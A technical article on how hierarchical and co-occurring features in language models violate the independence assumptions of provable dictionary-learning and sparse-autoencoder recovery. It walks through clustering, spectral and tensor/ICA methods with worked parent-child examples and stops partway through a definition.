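# Co-occurring and hierarchical features in language models, and the independence assumptions of dictionary learning

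## Features, supports and how to measure their dependence

Dictionary learning is the task of finding a hidden set of vectors from data points that are each a sum of a few of them. The method developed in neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers used it in the 1990s to break natural images into simple parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its present use on language models directly to that work. At every layer, a language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called an activation. Interpretability researchers hope to split the activation into features. A feature is a direction in activation space that the model is supposed to use for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Nobody has a list of these features, so researchers have to infer them from the activations.

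Certain algorithms provably find the hidden vectors in polynomial time, but the proofs assume, with varying strictness, that the vectors are active independently of one another. There is little reason to expect this in language, where a sentence about a golden retriever is also about a dog. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, describes the features of real networks as "rarely independent". How much this weakens the guarantees depends on how independence is defined and how far the features depart from it.

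### The model a = Ax

Nearly all the theory starts from the equation a = Ax. The activation a is a vector of n numbers. The dictionary A is a matrix with n rows and m columns, and column Aᵢ is the direction of feature i. The coefficients x are a vector of m numbers, almost all of them zero, so a = x₁A₁ + x₂A₂ + … + xₘAₘ has only a few nonzero terms. A dictionary with more columns than rows (m > n) is overcomplete. Real activations fit the equation approximately at best. Barez and colleagues treat the underlying idea, that concepts correspond to linear directions, as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

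The coefficients for an input can be described by their support and their values. The support is the set of features that are active on the input, and the values are the sizes and signs of those features' coefficients. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) gives each its own probability distribution. Co-occurrence and hierarchy are primarily properties of supports.

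In superposition, a space of n dimensions holds more than n features. This remains a hypothesis for language models. At most n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n at any fixed tolerance, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, call a dictionary incoherent if the inner product of any two unit-length columns is at most μ/√n, with μ no larger than order log n. Random directions meet this condition with high probability even when there are n¹⁰⁰ of them. Nearly perpendicular features interfere with each other, because a readout of one also picks up a little of every other active feature. In the smallest example that Shi and colleagues work through, two features, each either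 0 or 1, point in opposite directions along a single line, so that a = x₁ − x₂. A decoder that assigns positive activations to the first feature and negative ones to the second makes a mistake only when both fire together and cancel. Its error rate is therefore the rate at which they co-occur, which is p² if they fire independently, each at rate p.

The usual tool for estimating A from a language model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer whose units go by the name of latents. Its encoder computes the latents' activations f, and its decoder rebuilds the input from them:

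f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the summed activations of the latents. Designers want a small L0, the average number of latents active per input, but a count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so they penalise the summed activations instead. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k latents with the largest activations. Each column of W_dec is an estimate of one feature direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the small open model Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation, at L0 values from 80 to 320. Older dictionary-learning methods search for the best x separately for every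 data point. An SAE replaces this search with a single pass through the encoder, which is why it scales to language models.

Recovering a dictionary means finding the columns of A up to ambiguities that no amount of data can resolve. Reordering the columns along with their coefficients leaves every activation unchanged, as does flipping the signs of a column and its coefficient, or doubling one and halving the other. Theorists therefore fix the columns at unit length and count an algorithm as successful if, after some reordering and sign-flipping, each estimated column is within a small distance ε of a true one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows only non-negative coefficients, which removes the sign ambiguity. A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one, up to these ambiguities, that fits the data under the stated assumptions. Finding the coefficients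 x for an activation once A is known is a separate problem, and it can be easy even when finding A is impossible.

### Independent supports, and why proofs rely on them

The independent support model comes in two forms. In the first, each feature is active independently of the others. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, make each entry of the coefficient matrix nonzero with probability θ and draw the nonzero values from a symmetric distribution. In the second, the support is a uniformly random set of exactly k of the m features. Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, chose this form "for theoretical convenience" and expect their results to carry over to the first with minimal changes. The two forms are similar, but fixing the support size multiplies the probability that any two features co-occur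 by (1 − 1/k)/(1 − 1/m), which is about 0.95 for k = 20 and m = 3,200. Both forms also assume that every feature has the same firing rate, which is separate from independence and also unlikely to hold for language-model features.

One reason for assuming independence is that it simplifies the arithmetic. Many algorithms average some statistic over all samples and extract the columns of A from the result. With symmetric, independent signs, the products xᵢxⱼ of two different features average to zero regardless of their supports, so ordinary covariances contain no information about co-occurrence. The fourth-order averages of xᵢ²xⱼ² do. If the nonzero values are ±1, these averages equal P(i and j), the share of inputs on which both features fire. In general, this leaves about m²/2 unknown numbers mixed into the statistic. Under independence, each equals P(i)P(j), and the analyst can treat everything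 but the feature of interest as background of known size. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan describe how, without independence, samples with arbitrary supports can swamp the contribution of the well-behaved ones.

The other reason is that independence makes each feature appear with varying combinations of other features, which allows an algorithm to tell it apart from them. If two features always fired together with equal values, they would only ever contribute Aᵢ + Aⱼ, and no method could split the sum. Ruling out that case requires much less than full independence, and several theorems instead assume a bound on how far the rate of joint firing may exceed the product of the individual firing rates. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan remarked in 2018 that nobody knew whether assumptions as strong as the usual ones were necessary.

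The values need their own assumption, and whether it holds depends partly on the supports. Novikov and White consider symmetric signs "likely essential" to their proof. SAE latents are non-negative and so violate this condition, but Novikov and White propose subtracting one sample from another to fix this. The difference is still a sparse combination of the same columns, with at most twice as many active features, and each coefficient is equally likely to be negative or positive. This works if the supports are independent. But if "golden retriever" never fires without "dog", the two usually enter the difference from the same sample and have the same sign. The subtraction has then moved the dependence from the supports into the signs.

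### Hierarchy, correlation and exclusion

Hierarchy is one of several ways features can depend on one another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call two features hierarchical if the parent fires whenever the child does. In their standard example, the child is the token "short" and the parent is "starts with S". This hierarchy is strict, meaning that the child has zero probability of firing without its parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build this rule into their artificial data by setting a child's coefficient to zero whenever its parent is off.

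Softly correlated features can occur in any combination. For example, features about cooking and about family may fire together more often than chance, while each still often fires alone. To produce this kind of dependence, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw one Gaussian number per feature, with chosen correlations between the numbers, and switch on every feature whose number passes a threshold set by that feature's firing rate. If all the correlations are zero, the features fire independently.

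Children of the same parent are siblings, and siblings often exclude each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "dog" and "bird", which are both animals, though no creature is both. But siblings can also occur together, since "mammal" and "pet" are both children of "animal" and a dog can be both.

The discussion from here on uses a small example with invented rates. A parent feature fires on 5% of tokens. Each of its five children fires on 0.5% of tokens, always with the parent and never with another child. The parent could be "starts with S" and the children five particular S-words. In a million tokens, the parent fires 50,000 times and each child 5,000 times, so the parent fires without any child on half of its tokens. If the features were independent, a given child would fire with the parent on 250 tokens instead of 5,000, and two given children would fire together on 25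 tokens instead of none.

### Four measures of dependence

Lift is the ratio of actual co-occurrence to the co-occurrence expected if the features were independent. Normalised overlap divides the joint firing rate by the geometric mean of the two features' firing rates, which makes it the cosine between their on/off records. The Jaccard index is the share of tokens where both features fire among those where at least one does. The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two on/off records.

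| Measure | Formula | Parent and child, if independent | Parent and child, actual | Two siblings, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | P(i and j) / (P(i)P(j)) | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Normalised overlap | P(i and j) / √(P(i)P(j)) | 0.016 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | P(i and j) / P(i or j) | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Phi coefficient | (P(i and j) − P(i)P(j)) / √(P(i)(1 − P(i))P(j)(1 − P(j))) | 0 | 0.31 | −0.005 |

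The same pair has an extreme lift but rather mild values on the other three measures. Lift is the measure closest to what the proofs bound, but it depends heavily on rarity. For a strict hierarchy it equals 1/P(parent), whatever the child's rate, so a parent that fired on half of all tokens would have a lift of only 2 with each of its children, even though the children would still never fire without it.

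Normalised overlap, Jaccard and phi have the opposite weakness, since all three stay low when one feature is much rarer than the other. For two features firing at 5% and 0.5%, the highest possible phi is 0.31. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which uses phi to judge whether a new training method yields less entangled latents, argues that changes in firing rate alone cannot change phi, because the formula already normalises by the rates. This is true of independent pairs, whose phi is zero at any rate, but not of nested pairs. If the child's rate doubles from 0.5% to 1% and it still fires only when its parent does, phi rises from 0.31 to 0.44.

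All four measures are also symmetric, while hierarchy has a direction. Two features that each fire on 5% of tokens and share 1.6% of tokens have the same normalised overlap, 0.32, as the parent and child in the example, with no hierarchy between them. Conditional rates distinguish the two cases. In the example, P(parent given child) is 1 and P(child given parent) is 0.1. The larger of the two rates is the overlap coefficient, which *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists with Jaccard and phi as a way to compare SAE latents that fire together. Chen and colleagues' recovery theorem requires the largest conditional rate over all pairs to be far below 1/√m, but a single strict hierarchy raises it to 1.

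Exclusion is the hardest pattern to detect. Two siblings with a phi of −0.005 look almost the same as an independent pair, and only lift shows a clear difference, 0 against 1. Even lift needs a lot of data. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, two independent features at these rates would fire together 2.5 times on average, and about one such pair in twelve would never fire together. A shared parent does not generally make siblings' lift low. If the children fired independently of each other whenever the parent was on, any two of them would have a lift of 20, the same as parent and child.

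### Latents are not features

These figures describe features, which nobody observes directly in a language model. Researchers can count how often latents fire together, but latents are estimates of features and can be badly wrong. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared nine SAEs that differed only in their random starting point and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When firing rates varied widely between features, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most frequent ones, while still explaining about 71% of the variance. Co-occurrence cannot have caused this poor recovery, because the features in that test fired independently.

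When features depend on each other, measuring that dependence from their latents can give the wrong result. In the failure that Chanin and colleagues call absorption, the parent's latent never fires when a child is present. The parent and child latents then never fire together, so counting latents gives a lift of 0 for a pair of features whose true lift is 20.

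## Recovering a dictionary by clustering samples, and where hierarchy breaks it

Dictionary learning must recover both the dictionary A and the supports, where a support is the set of features active in one sample (here, one activation). Knowing either would let us work out the other, but both are unknown at the start. The clustering algorithm of Arora and colleagues gets around this by finding samples that share a feature before estimating that feature's direction. Following a parent feature and its child through the algorithm's steps shows where its guarantee fails.

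### From pairs of samples to clusters

Take two samples, a = Ax and a′ = Ax′. Their inner product is a sum over pairs of active features, one from each sample:

⟨a, a′⟩ = Σₚ Σ_q xₚ x′_q ⟨Aₚ, A_q⟩

If the samples have no feature in common, every term in the sum involves two different columns, and incoherence keeps each inner product of columns below μ/√n. There are up to k² such terms, where k is the number of active features, but they mostly cancel because their signs are random, and the total is usually around kμ/√n or less. If the samples share exactly one feature i, the sum also contains xᵢx′ᵢ, whose size is at least 1. A threshold of 1/2 separates the two cases if k is below a small constant times √n/(μ log n). Without random signs, the proof has to use the worst-case sum of all k² terms, which limits k to about n^(1/4)/√μ.

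The test can miss a connection between two samples that share two features, because the product may be positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the two can cancel. But with high probability, the test never connects samples that share no features.

The algorithm then builds a connection graph, with one node per sample and an edge between any two samples that pass the test. An edge means that two samples share some feature, but it doesn't identify which one, so three samples can all be connected to each other even if each pair shares a different feature.

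To settle this, the algorithm counts the samples connected to all three. If the three have feature i in common, then nearly every further sample containing i is connected to all of them, which happens with probability at least k/2m. If they have no common feature, a further sample has to meet each of the three supports separately. Under uniformly random supports, the probability of that is at most

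k⁶/m³ + 3k³(s₁₂ + s₁₃ + s₂₃)/m²

where s₁₂ is the number of features that the first two samples share, and so on. When k is below a small constant times m^(2/5), this is much smaller than k/2m. With p samples in total, the algorithm sets its threshold at T = pk/10m common neighbours. It needs p to be of order (m²/k²) log m for the counts to be reliable.

The algorithm uses the triple test to build clusters. It picks a random edge, joining samples u and v, and collects every sample w for which u, v and w have at least T common neighbours. If u and v share only feature i, the resulting set contains exactly the samples with i. In that case, Arora and colleagues call u and v an identifying pair for i. If u and v share both i and j, the set contains all the samples with i and all those with j. The algorithm removes these mixtures at the end by deleting any set whose starting pair also lies inside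 a strictly smaller set. A random edge is an identifying pair for a given feature with probability of order 1/m, so about m log² m draws are enough to find one for every feature. Each sample belongs to one cluster for each of its active features, so the clusters overlap.

### From a cluster to a column

Every sample in feature i's cluster contains some multiple of Aᵢ. Arora and colleagues give two ways to extract it.

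The first is to average the samples in the cluster after splitting them by the sign of xᵢ, since its positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. To find the split, the algorithm looks for pairs of samples that appear together in this cluster and in no other. Such a pair shares only feature i, so its inner product is positive if the two values of xᵢ have the same sign and negative if they don't. Chaining these comparisons splits the cluster into a positive and a negative half. In the average over one half, the other features cancel because their signs are random, leaving a vector that points along Aᵢ.

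The second method computes the average of aaᵀ over the cluster and takes its top singular vector, the direction in which the samples vary most. Along Aᵢ the average squared length is at least 1. Every other feature j contributes its average squared coefficient among samples containing i, assumed in the proof to be (k − 1)/(m − 1). The total contribution in any direction perpendicular to Aᵢ is therefore small. The error is of order μk/√n or √(k/m), whichever is larger, and more samples do not reduce it. On noiseless data, a separate refinement procedure can shrink the error by a constant factor per round if the error starts below about 1/(100k).

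### What the two theorems assume about supports

Arora and colleagues prove recovery for two classes of distributions. In both, every feature fires at a rate of order k/m, though the constants can differ between features.

| | Class Γ | Class D |
|---|---|---|
| Joint firing | For every set of ℓ features, P(all active) ≤ c^ℓ × the product of their firing rates, with c constant | P(i and j) ≤ n^ε P(i)P(j), and P(i, j and t) ≤ o(n^(1/4)) P(i)P(j)P(t) |
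| Values | Size between 1 and a constant C, mean zero, independent given the support | Size between 1 and C; the mean can differ from zero and values can depend on other active features |
| Largest k, up to a constant | The smaller of m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1)) and √n/(μ log n), for ℓ ≥ 3 | The smaller of m^(1/4) and n^(1/4−ε/2)/√μ |
| Error per column | As small as desired | Of order k√μ/n^(1/4−ε/2) |

Neither class requires features to fire independently. In class Γ, features can fire together several times more often than chance, as long as the multiple stays bounded while n, m and k grow. In class D, the multiple can grow too, up to n^ε for pairs, where ε is a small exponent, and more slowly than n^(1/4) for triples. Class D requires a much smaller k, however, and leaves a fixed error. Independent component analysis, by comparison, requires any four features to fire exactly independently when the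 dictionary is overcomplete. Both classes set only an upper bound on joint firing, so they allow siblings that never fire together.

Class D fits SAE latents more naturally because it allows non-negative values. Arora and colleagues suspect that the mean-zero condition in class Γ matters beyond their proof. In their experiments, K-SVD, a popular dictionary-learning heuristic without comparable guarantees, performed worse when they violated this condition.

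The condition on firing rates matters even when features are independent. Suppose k/m is 0.36%, so that the threshold T corresponds to 0.036% of all samples, and two independent features each fire on 5% of samples. They fire together on 0.25% of samples, about seven times the threshold. If u and v share the first feature and w contains only the second, all the samples with both features can be common neighbours of u, v and w, so w ends up in the wrong cluster.

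### The lift of a strict child

A strict child has a lift of 1/P(parent) with its parent, which is 20 in the running example, because P(parent and child) equals P(child). Adding a third feature that fires independently of both leaves the lift at 1/P(parent). If the third feature is instead a strict parent of the parent, the triple's lift rises to 1/(P(parent)P(grandparent)).

Both classes rule out strict hierarchy asymptotically. A parent that fires at a rate of order k/m has a lift of order m/k with each of its children. In class Γ with ℓ = 3, k is at most of order m^(2/5), so the lift is at least of order m^(3/5) and exceeds any constant bound as m grows. Larger ℓ changes the exponent but not the conclusion. In class D, k is at most of order m^(1/4), so the lift is at least of order m^(3/4), and therefore at least of order n^(3/4) for an overcomplete dictionary. The permitted lift of n^ε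 cannot reach this order, because the bound on k has already shrunk to a constant at ε = 1/2. A parent with a fixed rate such as 5% would keep a lift of 20 at any problem size, but it would violate the condition that all rates are of order k/m.

Chanin and colleagues found the "short" latent standing in for "starts with S" in an SAE from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. This SAE has m = 16,384 latents, of which about k = 59 are active per token, and the activations have n = 2,304 dimensions. If latents are a fair guide to the number and rate of the features, which is doubtful, the average feature fires on 0.36% of tokens. A parent at that rate has a lift of about 278 with each strict child. With a grandparent at the same rate, the triple's lift is about 77,000. For comparison, n^(1/4) is about 7.

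This comparison is only suggestive. A condition like o(n^(1/4)) describes a sequence of increasingly large problems, and a single model could belong to many such sequences. Class Γ's constant c is also unspecified, and c = 17 would formally allow a pairwise lift of 278. The lift also varies a lot between parents, and is below 7 for any parent that fires on more than about 14% of tokens. In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues used to demonstrate absorption, the parent fires on 25% of samples and the child on 5%, so the lift is 4.

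At this scale, the samples are not sparse enough for clustering to work, even without co-occurrence. If the feature directions are random and the values are ±1, the inner product of two samples with disjoint supports has a standard deviation of about k/√n = 59/48, or 1.2, while the signal from one shared feature is 1. The first test would therefore fail on independent features, and k would have to be below 10 for a threshold of 1/2 to work tolerably. Hierarchy is a second obstacle, which a smaller k does not remove.

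### Why the child's cluster never appears

Suppose all the other features behave as the theorem assumes and k is small enough. Any two samples that contain the child also contain the parent, so they share at least two features. The child therefore has no identifying pair, no matter how many samples there are.

Suppose samples u and v both contain the child, and w contains the parent without the child. All three share the parent, so they have many common neighbours, and the triple test adds w to the set that u and v generate. It also adds every other sample with the parent, so the set is the parent's whole cluster. The algorithm also finds this cluster from pairs that share only the parent, and it discards the duplicate. In the running example, 95% of pairs of samples containing the parent have no child in common, so the algorithm finds the parent easily, but all five children are missing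 from the output. Arora and colleagues also describe a version that compares larger groups of samples to allow larger k, but it has the same problem because every sample containing the child also contains the parent.

A few exceptions to the strict hierarchy would not help much. Suppose the child fires without its parent 1% of the time, u and v share only the child, and w contains only the parent. The three samples have no common feature, but another sample with both parent and child can connect to u and v through the child and to w through the parent. Nearly all of the child's samples contain both, so the count of common neighbours is about as high as for a true match, and w still enters the set.

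This step therefore depends on the conditional rate, the share of a feature's samples in which the other feature is also active. Lift alone can mislead. Two features that each fire on 0.2% of tokens with a lift of 20 fire together on 0.008%, so each is active in only 4% of the other's samples. If 0.2% is also the average rate k/m, the samples with both features fall below the threshold, and the algorithm can separate the two clusters. The parent and child in the running example have the same lift of 20, but the parent is active in all of the child's samples. In explaining how to relax their assumptions, Arora and colleagues note that their clustering argument tolerates significant positive correlation if two supports overlap in two or more places about k times less often than in one.

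The averaging method would also fail if it were given the exact set of samples that contain the child. It can compare signs only between two samples that appear together in no other cluster, and every pair here also appears together in the parent's cluster.

The singular-vector method does run, but the gap it depends on has gone. Within the child's cluster, the parent's average squared coefficient is about 1 instead of (k − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.0035 at the sizes above. If the values are ±1 with independent signs, and the other features are negligible, the average of aaᵀ is

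A_c A_cᵀ + A_p A_pᵀ

for child c and parent p. Its singular vectors point along A_c + A_p and A_c − A_p, and the inner product of the two columns determines which comes first. Either one is about 45° from both true directions. If the columns are exactly perpendicular, the two singular values tie, and sampling noise picks an arbitrary direction in the plane. If the parent tends to have larger coefficients than the child, the top vector moves towards the parent, even though this is the child's cluster. And if both features always have the value 1, the matrix becomes (A_c + A_p)(A_c + A_p)ᵀ and the answer is their sum.

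The data may still contain enough information to recover the child's column. After recovering the parent's column, one could subtract the parent's contribution from every sample and cluster again. Two samples with the child would then share only the child. The theorem does not cover this procedure, and errors in the parent's column would carry over into the second clustering.

### The same weakness in a second clustering algorithm

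Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli independently developed a similar method in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013). They assume that each support is a uniformly random set of k features. Their algorithm also connects samples with large inner products, then picks two connected samples as anchors and collects all the samples connected to both. The number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to m, while the number Arora, Ge and Moitra need can grow like m². However, Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli have to assume fewer active features per sample.

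The main difference is how the algorithm rejects anchors that share more than one feature. It divides the anchors' common neighbours into pairs and checks how many of the pairs are connected. If the anchors share only feature i, nearly all their common neighbours contain i, and at most a fraction 24k³/m of the pairs are unconnected. If the anchors share both i and j, one neighbour in a pair may contain only i and the other only j. Agarwal and colleagues prove that more than 1/16 of the pairs are then unconnected, so the algorithm accepts the anchors only if more than 61/64 of the pairs are connected. The proof requires k³ ≤ m/1,536, which allows at most two active features per sample when m = 16,384.

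The bound of 1/16 relies on samples that contain one of the shared features without the other. When the anchors share a strict child and its parent, no neighbour contains the child alone, and nearly all neighbours contain the parent. In the running example with ±1 values, ignoring unrelated features, about 98% of the pairs are connected, so the test accepts the anchors as if they shared a single feature. The singular vector of the collected samples is close to the parent's direction. The algorithm already has that column from other anchors, so it drops the new copy and again fails to recover the child.

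Agarwal and colleagues suggest that their analysis could extend to other supports under an expansion condition. Roughly, this condition requires that each feature appear in a diverse enough set of samples and that no two features share a large fraction of their samples. A strict child shares all of its samples with its parent, so a condition of this type seems to exclude it.

Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014), in *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, note that these early methods all require two random supports to overlap in no more than a constant number of features. They were concerned with density, since overlaps become large once k is well above √n. With 59 active features out of 16,384, two independent supports would share only 0.2 features on average. Hierarchy can produce overlaps even when samples are sparse, because two samples that share a feature deep in a tree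 also share all of its ancestors. The paper's alternative algorithm handles much larger k, but it takes more than polynomial time and assumes that features are at least pairwise independent, which would require a lift of exactly 1.

### Reweighting by pairs of samples

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, replaced the connection graph with a spectral method. They use it to find a rough dictionary, which a form of gradient descent then improves. The method picks two samples u and v, weights every other sample a by ⟨a, u⟩⟨a, v⟩, and averages:

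M = average of ⟨a, u⟩⟨a, v⟩ aaᵀ

The weight tends to be large when a shares features with both u and v. If u and v share only feature i, M is close to a multiple of AᵢAᵢᵀ, and its top singular vector is close to Aᵢ. If they share two features, M should have two large singular values. The algorithm therefore keeps the top singular vector only if the first singular value is at least of order k/m and the second is smaller by a factor of about log m. It needs on the order of mk samples, up to logarithmic factors, and works for k up to a small constant times √n/(μ log n).

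The condition on supports requires P(i and j) to be of order k²/m² for every pair. This bounds the probability on both sides, so as written it excludes siblings that never fire together as well as children that always fire with a parent. Excluding the siblings is probably unnecessary, since the error bounds in the proof use only the upper bound.

The upper half is needed to keep the cross-terms in M small. Every pair of features i and j contributes cross-terms of the form P(i and j) βᵢβ′ᵢAⱼAⱼᵀ and P(i and j) βᵢβ′ⱼAᵢAⱼᵀ, where βᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, u⟩ and β′ᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, v⟩ are close to the coefficients of i in u and v. When the joint rate is of order k²/m², the cross-terms together are smaller than the wanted term by a logarithmic factor. For a strict child, the joint rate is the child's own firing rate, so its cross-terms with the parent are as large as its own term.

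The effect is easy to compute if the values are ±1, the columns are perpendicular and unrelated features are negligible. Let u and v each contain the parent and the child with coefficients of +1. Then

M = 2P(c) A_c A_cᵀ + (P(p) + P(c)) A_p A_pᵀ + 2P(c)(A_c A_pᵀ + A_p A_cᵀ)

In the running example, where the parent fires ten times as often as the child, the top singular vector is about 12° away from the parent's direction, tilted towards the child's. If the parent fires only twice as often, the vector has a cosine of 0.62 with the child and 0.79 with the parent, and is nearly parallel to A_c + A_p. The second singular value is then about a tenth of the first. The theorem doesn't specify the constants that determine whether the algorithm would accept this mixture. As the two firing rates become equal, M approaches 2P(c)(A_c + A_p)(A_c + A_p)ᵀ, which has only one nonzero singular value and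 easily passes the test. Other sign patterns in u and v give the difference A_c − A_p instead.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan describe the general version of this problem in their semirandom model, where most supports are arbitrary and only a few are random. If a group of features fires together most of the time, some choices of u and v produce a matrix that is close to rank one, but its top singular vector can lie along the sum of the group's columns. They consider this more serious than the noise that the cross-terms add to correct choices of u and v, because the matrices that wrong choices produce are very hard to control.

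## Tensor and moment methods, and how much dependence they allow

Moment methods average products of activation entries over the whole dataset and extract the columns of A from the averages. This avoids the pairwise comparisons that limit clustering to very sparse samples. Dependence between features adds terms to the averages, and the guarantees differ mainly in how large those terms may be.

### Why fourth moments contain the columns

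Take a unit vector u and project every activation onto it, which gives ⟨a, u⟩ = Σᵢ xᵢ⟨Aᵢ, u⟩. The average of ⟨a, u⟩² depends only on the covariance of the activations, and many different dictionaries can produce the same covariance. The average of ⟨a, u⟩⁴ contains more information. Writing E for an average over samples, and assuming random, independent signs, it equals

E⟨a, u⟩⁴ = Σᵢ E[xᵢ⁴]⟨Aᵢ, u⟩⁴ + 3 Σ_(i≠j) E[xᵢ²xⱼ²]⟨Aᵢ, u⟩²⟨Aⱼ, u⟩²

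The coefficients of this polynomial in u form the fourth moment tensor, an array with n⁴ entries. Each term of the first sum is a rank-one tensor, whose entries are products of entries of a single column Aᵢ. The terms of the second sum combine entries from two columns.

If the features are independent, E[xᵢ²xⱼ²] equals E[xᵢ²]E[xⱼ²], and subtracting 3(E⟨a, u⟩²)² cancels the second sum. The result is the fourth cumulant, Σᵢ λᵢ⟨Aᵢ, u⟩⁴ with λᵢ = E[xᵢ⁴] − 3E[xᵢ²]², which has one rank-one term per feature. A Gaussian feature has λᵢ = 0, so its term vanishes. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) shows that only one set of rank-one terms adds up to this tensor if the columns are in general position and at most n(n − 1)/2 features are non-Gaussian, where n is the activation dimension. For n = 2,304, that limit is about 2.65 million.

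*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) describes FOOBI, an algorithm that finds these terms for up to a constant times n² columns. FOOBI reshapes the tensor into an n² × n² matrix and uses a singular value decomposition to find the space that the matrices AᵢAᵢᵀ span. It then searches this space for rank-one matrices. Under independence, the only such matrices are multiples of the AᵢAᵢᵀ, and each one gives a column.

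Dependence interferes with the search. If the values are ±1, the cumulant keeps a cross-term for features i and j with a coefficient proportional to P(i and j) − P(i)P(j). When this isn't zero, the space also contains AᵢAⱼᵀ + AⱼAᵢᵀ. Combining that with AᵢAᵢᵀ and AⱼAⱼᵀ gives a rank-one matrix for every weighted sum of the two columns, so the algorithm cannot identify the two true columns. *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares* (Ma, Shi and Steurer, 2016) analyses a variant of FOOBI that tolerates a small error in the tensor, so the search may still work when the dependence is weak. But for the parent and child in the running example, P(i and j) − P(i)P(j) is 0.00475, nearly as large as the child's own λ of 0.0049.

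### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers A when the coefficients are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. Arora and colleagues note that the provable ICA algorithms require supports that are at least 3-wise independent if the dictionary is undercomplete (no more columns than dimensions), and 4-wise independent if it is overcomplete. Under 3-wise independence, any three features fire together at a rate of exactly P(i)P(j)P(t) and any two at P(i)P(j), so every pair has a lift of 1. This excludes both the parent–child pairs and the siblings in the running example.

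But ICA's other assumptions are weak. It doesn't need sparse coefficients or random signs, because cumulants correct for nonzero means. Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, gave the first provably polynomial-time algorithm for the overcomplete case. It allows any number of columns, provided they meet a nondegeneracy condition. According to *Fast and robust tensor decomposition with applications to dictionary learning* (2017), the error in ICA's tensor shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows, which is not true of the methods below that permit dependence.

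In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer. Standard fitting converged on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. This rose to 10 after they scaled every activation to unit length and accepted fits in which 95% of the components had settled. The components were competitive with public SAEs at locating known concepts, and better for targeted interventions that changed only a few components. These results are good evidence that ICA finds useful directions, but not that the features are independent, because the algorithm returns the least Gaussian projections it finds whether or not independent features produced them. It also returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, so it cannot recover all the features of an overcomplete dictionary.

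### What the square case tolerates

If A is square and invertible, it can be identified under much weaker conditions than independence. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, proved this for several kinds of dependence, such as features whose variances rise and fall together. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, showed that for sufficiently general distributions with pairwise mean independence, the cumulants determine A up to the order and scale of its columns. Pairwise mean independence means that knowing one coefficient doesn't change the expected value of any other. If even one of these pairwise conditions fails, the cumulants generally don't determine A.

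Random signs are enough to ensure mean independence. If each active feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of everything else, its expected value is zero whatever else is firing. The supports can then follow any pattern, including a strict hierarchy. Ribot and colleagues give, as one example, a tree in which each source is a leaf and its value is the product of independent random factors along the path from the root. If a factor is zero, every leaf below it is zero.

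"Sufficiently general" includes a further condition. For fourth-order cumulants, the features' own cumulants must all differ after each feature is scaled to unit variance. For features that fire with values ±1, feature i's cumulant after scaling is 1/P(i) − 3, and the cross-term between i and j is their lift minus 1. In the running example, the parent's cumulant is 17, each child's is 197, and the cross-term between parent and child is 19. The parent and child can be told apart, but any two siblings have the same cumulant. Two siblings that never fire together contribute only ±Aᵢ or ±Aⱼ. If these columns are perpendicular, rotating both by 45° gives another dictionary that fits equally well, in which the two features always fire together with values of ±1/√2. Both versions are mean independent, and although the original is sparser, the theorem does not use sparsity.

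These results would be encouraging for hierarchical features if language models had no more features than dimensions. None of them covers an overcomplete dictionary.

### Barak, Kelner and Steurer's nice distributions

Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, handle overcomplete dictionaries without requiring the cross-terms to vanish. They treat the cross-terms as noise and use a decomposition algorithm that can cope with a lot of it. For an even number d, they call a distribution of coefficients (d, τ)-nice if

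- E[xᵢᵈ] = 1 for every feature i,
- E[xᵢ^(d/2) xⱼ^(d/2)] ≤ τ for every pair of different features,
- every non-square moment up to degree d is zero. A moment is non-square if some coefficient in it has an odd power, as in E[xᵢxⱼ], E[xᵢ³xⱼ] or E[xᵢ²xⱼxₜ].

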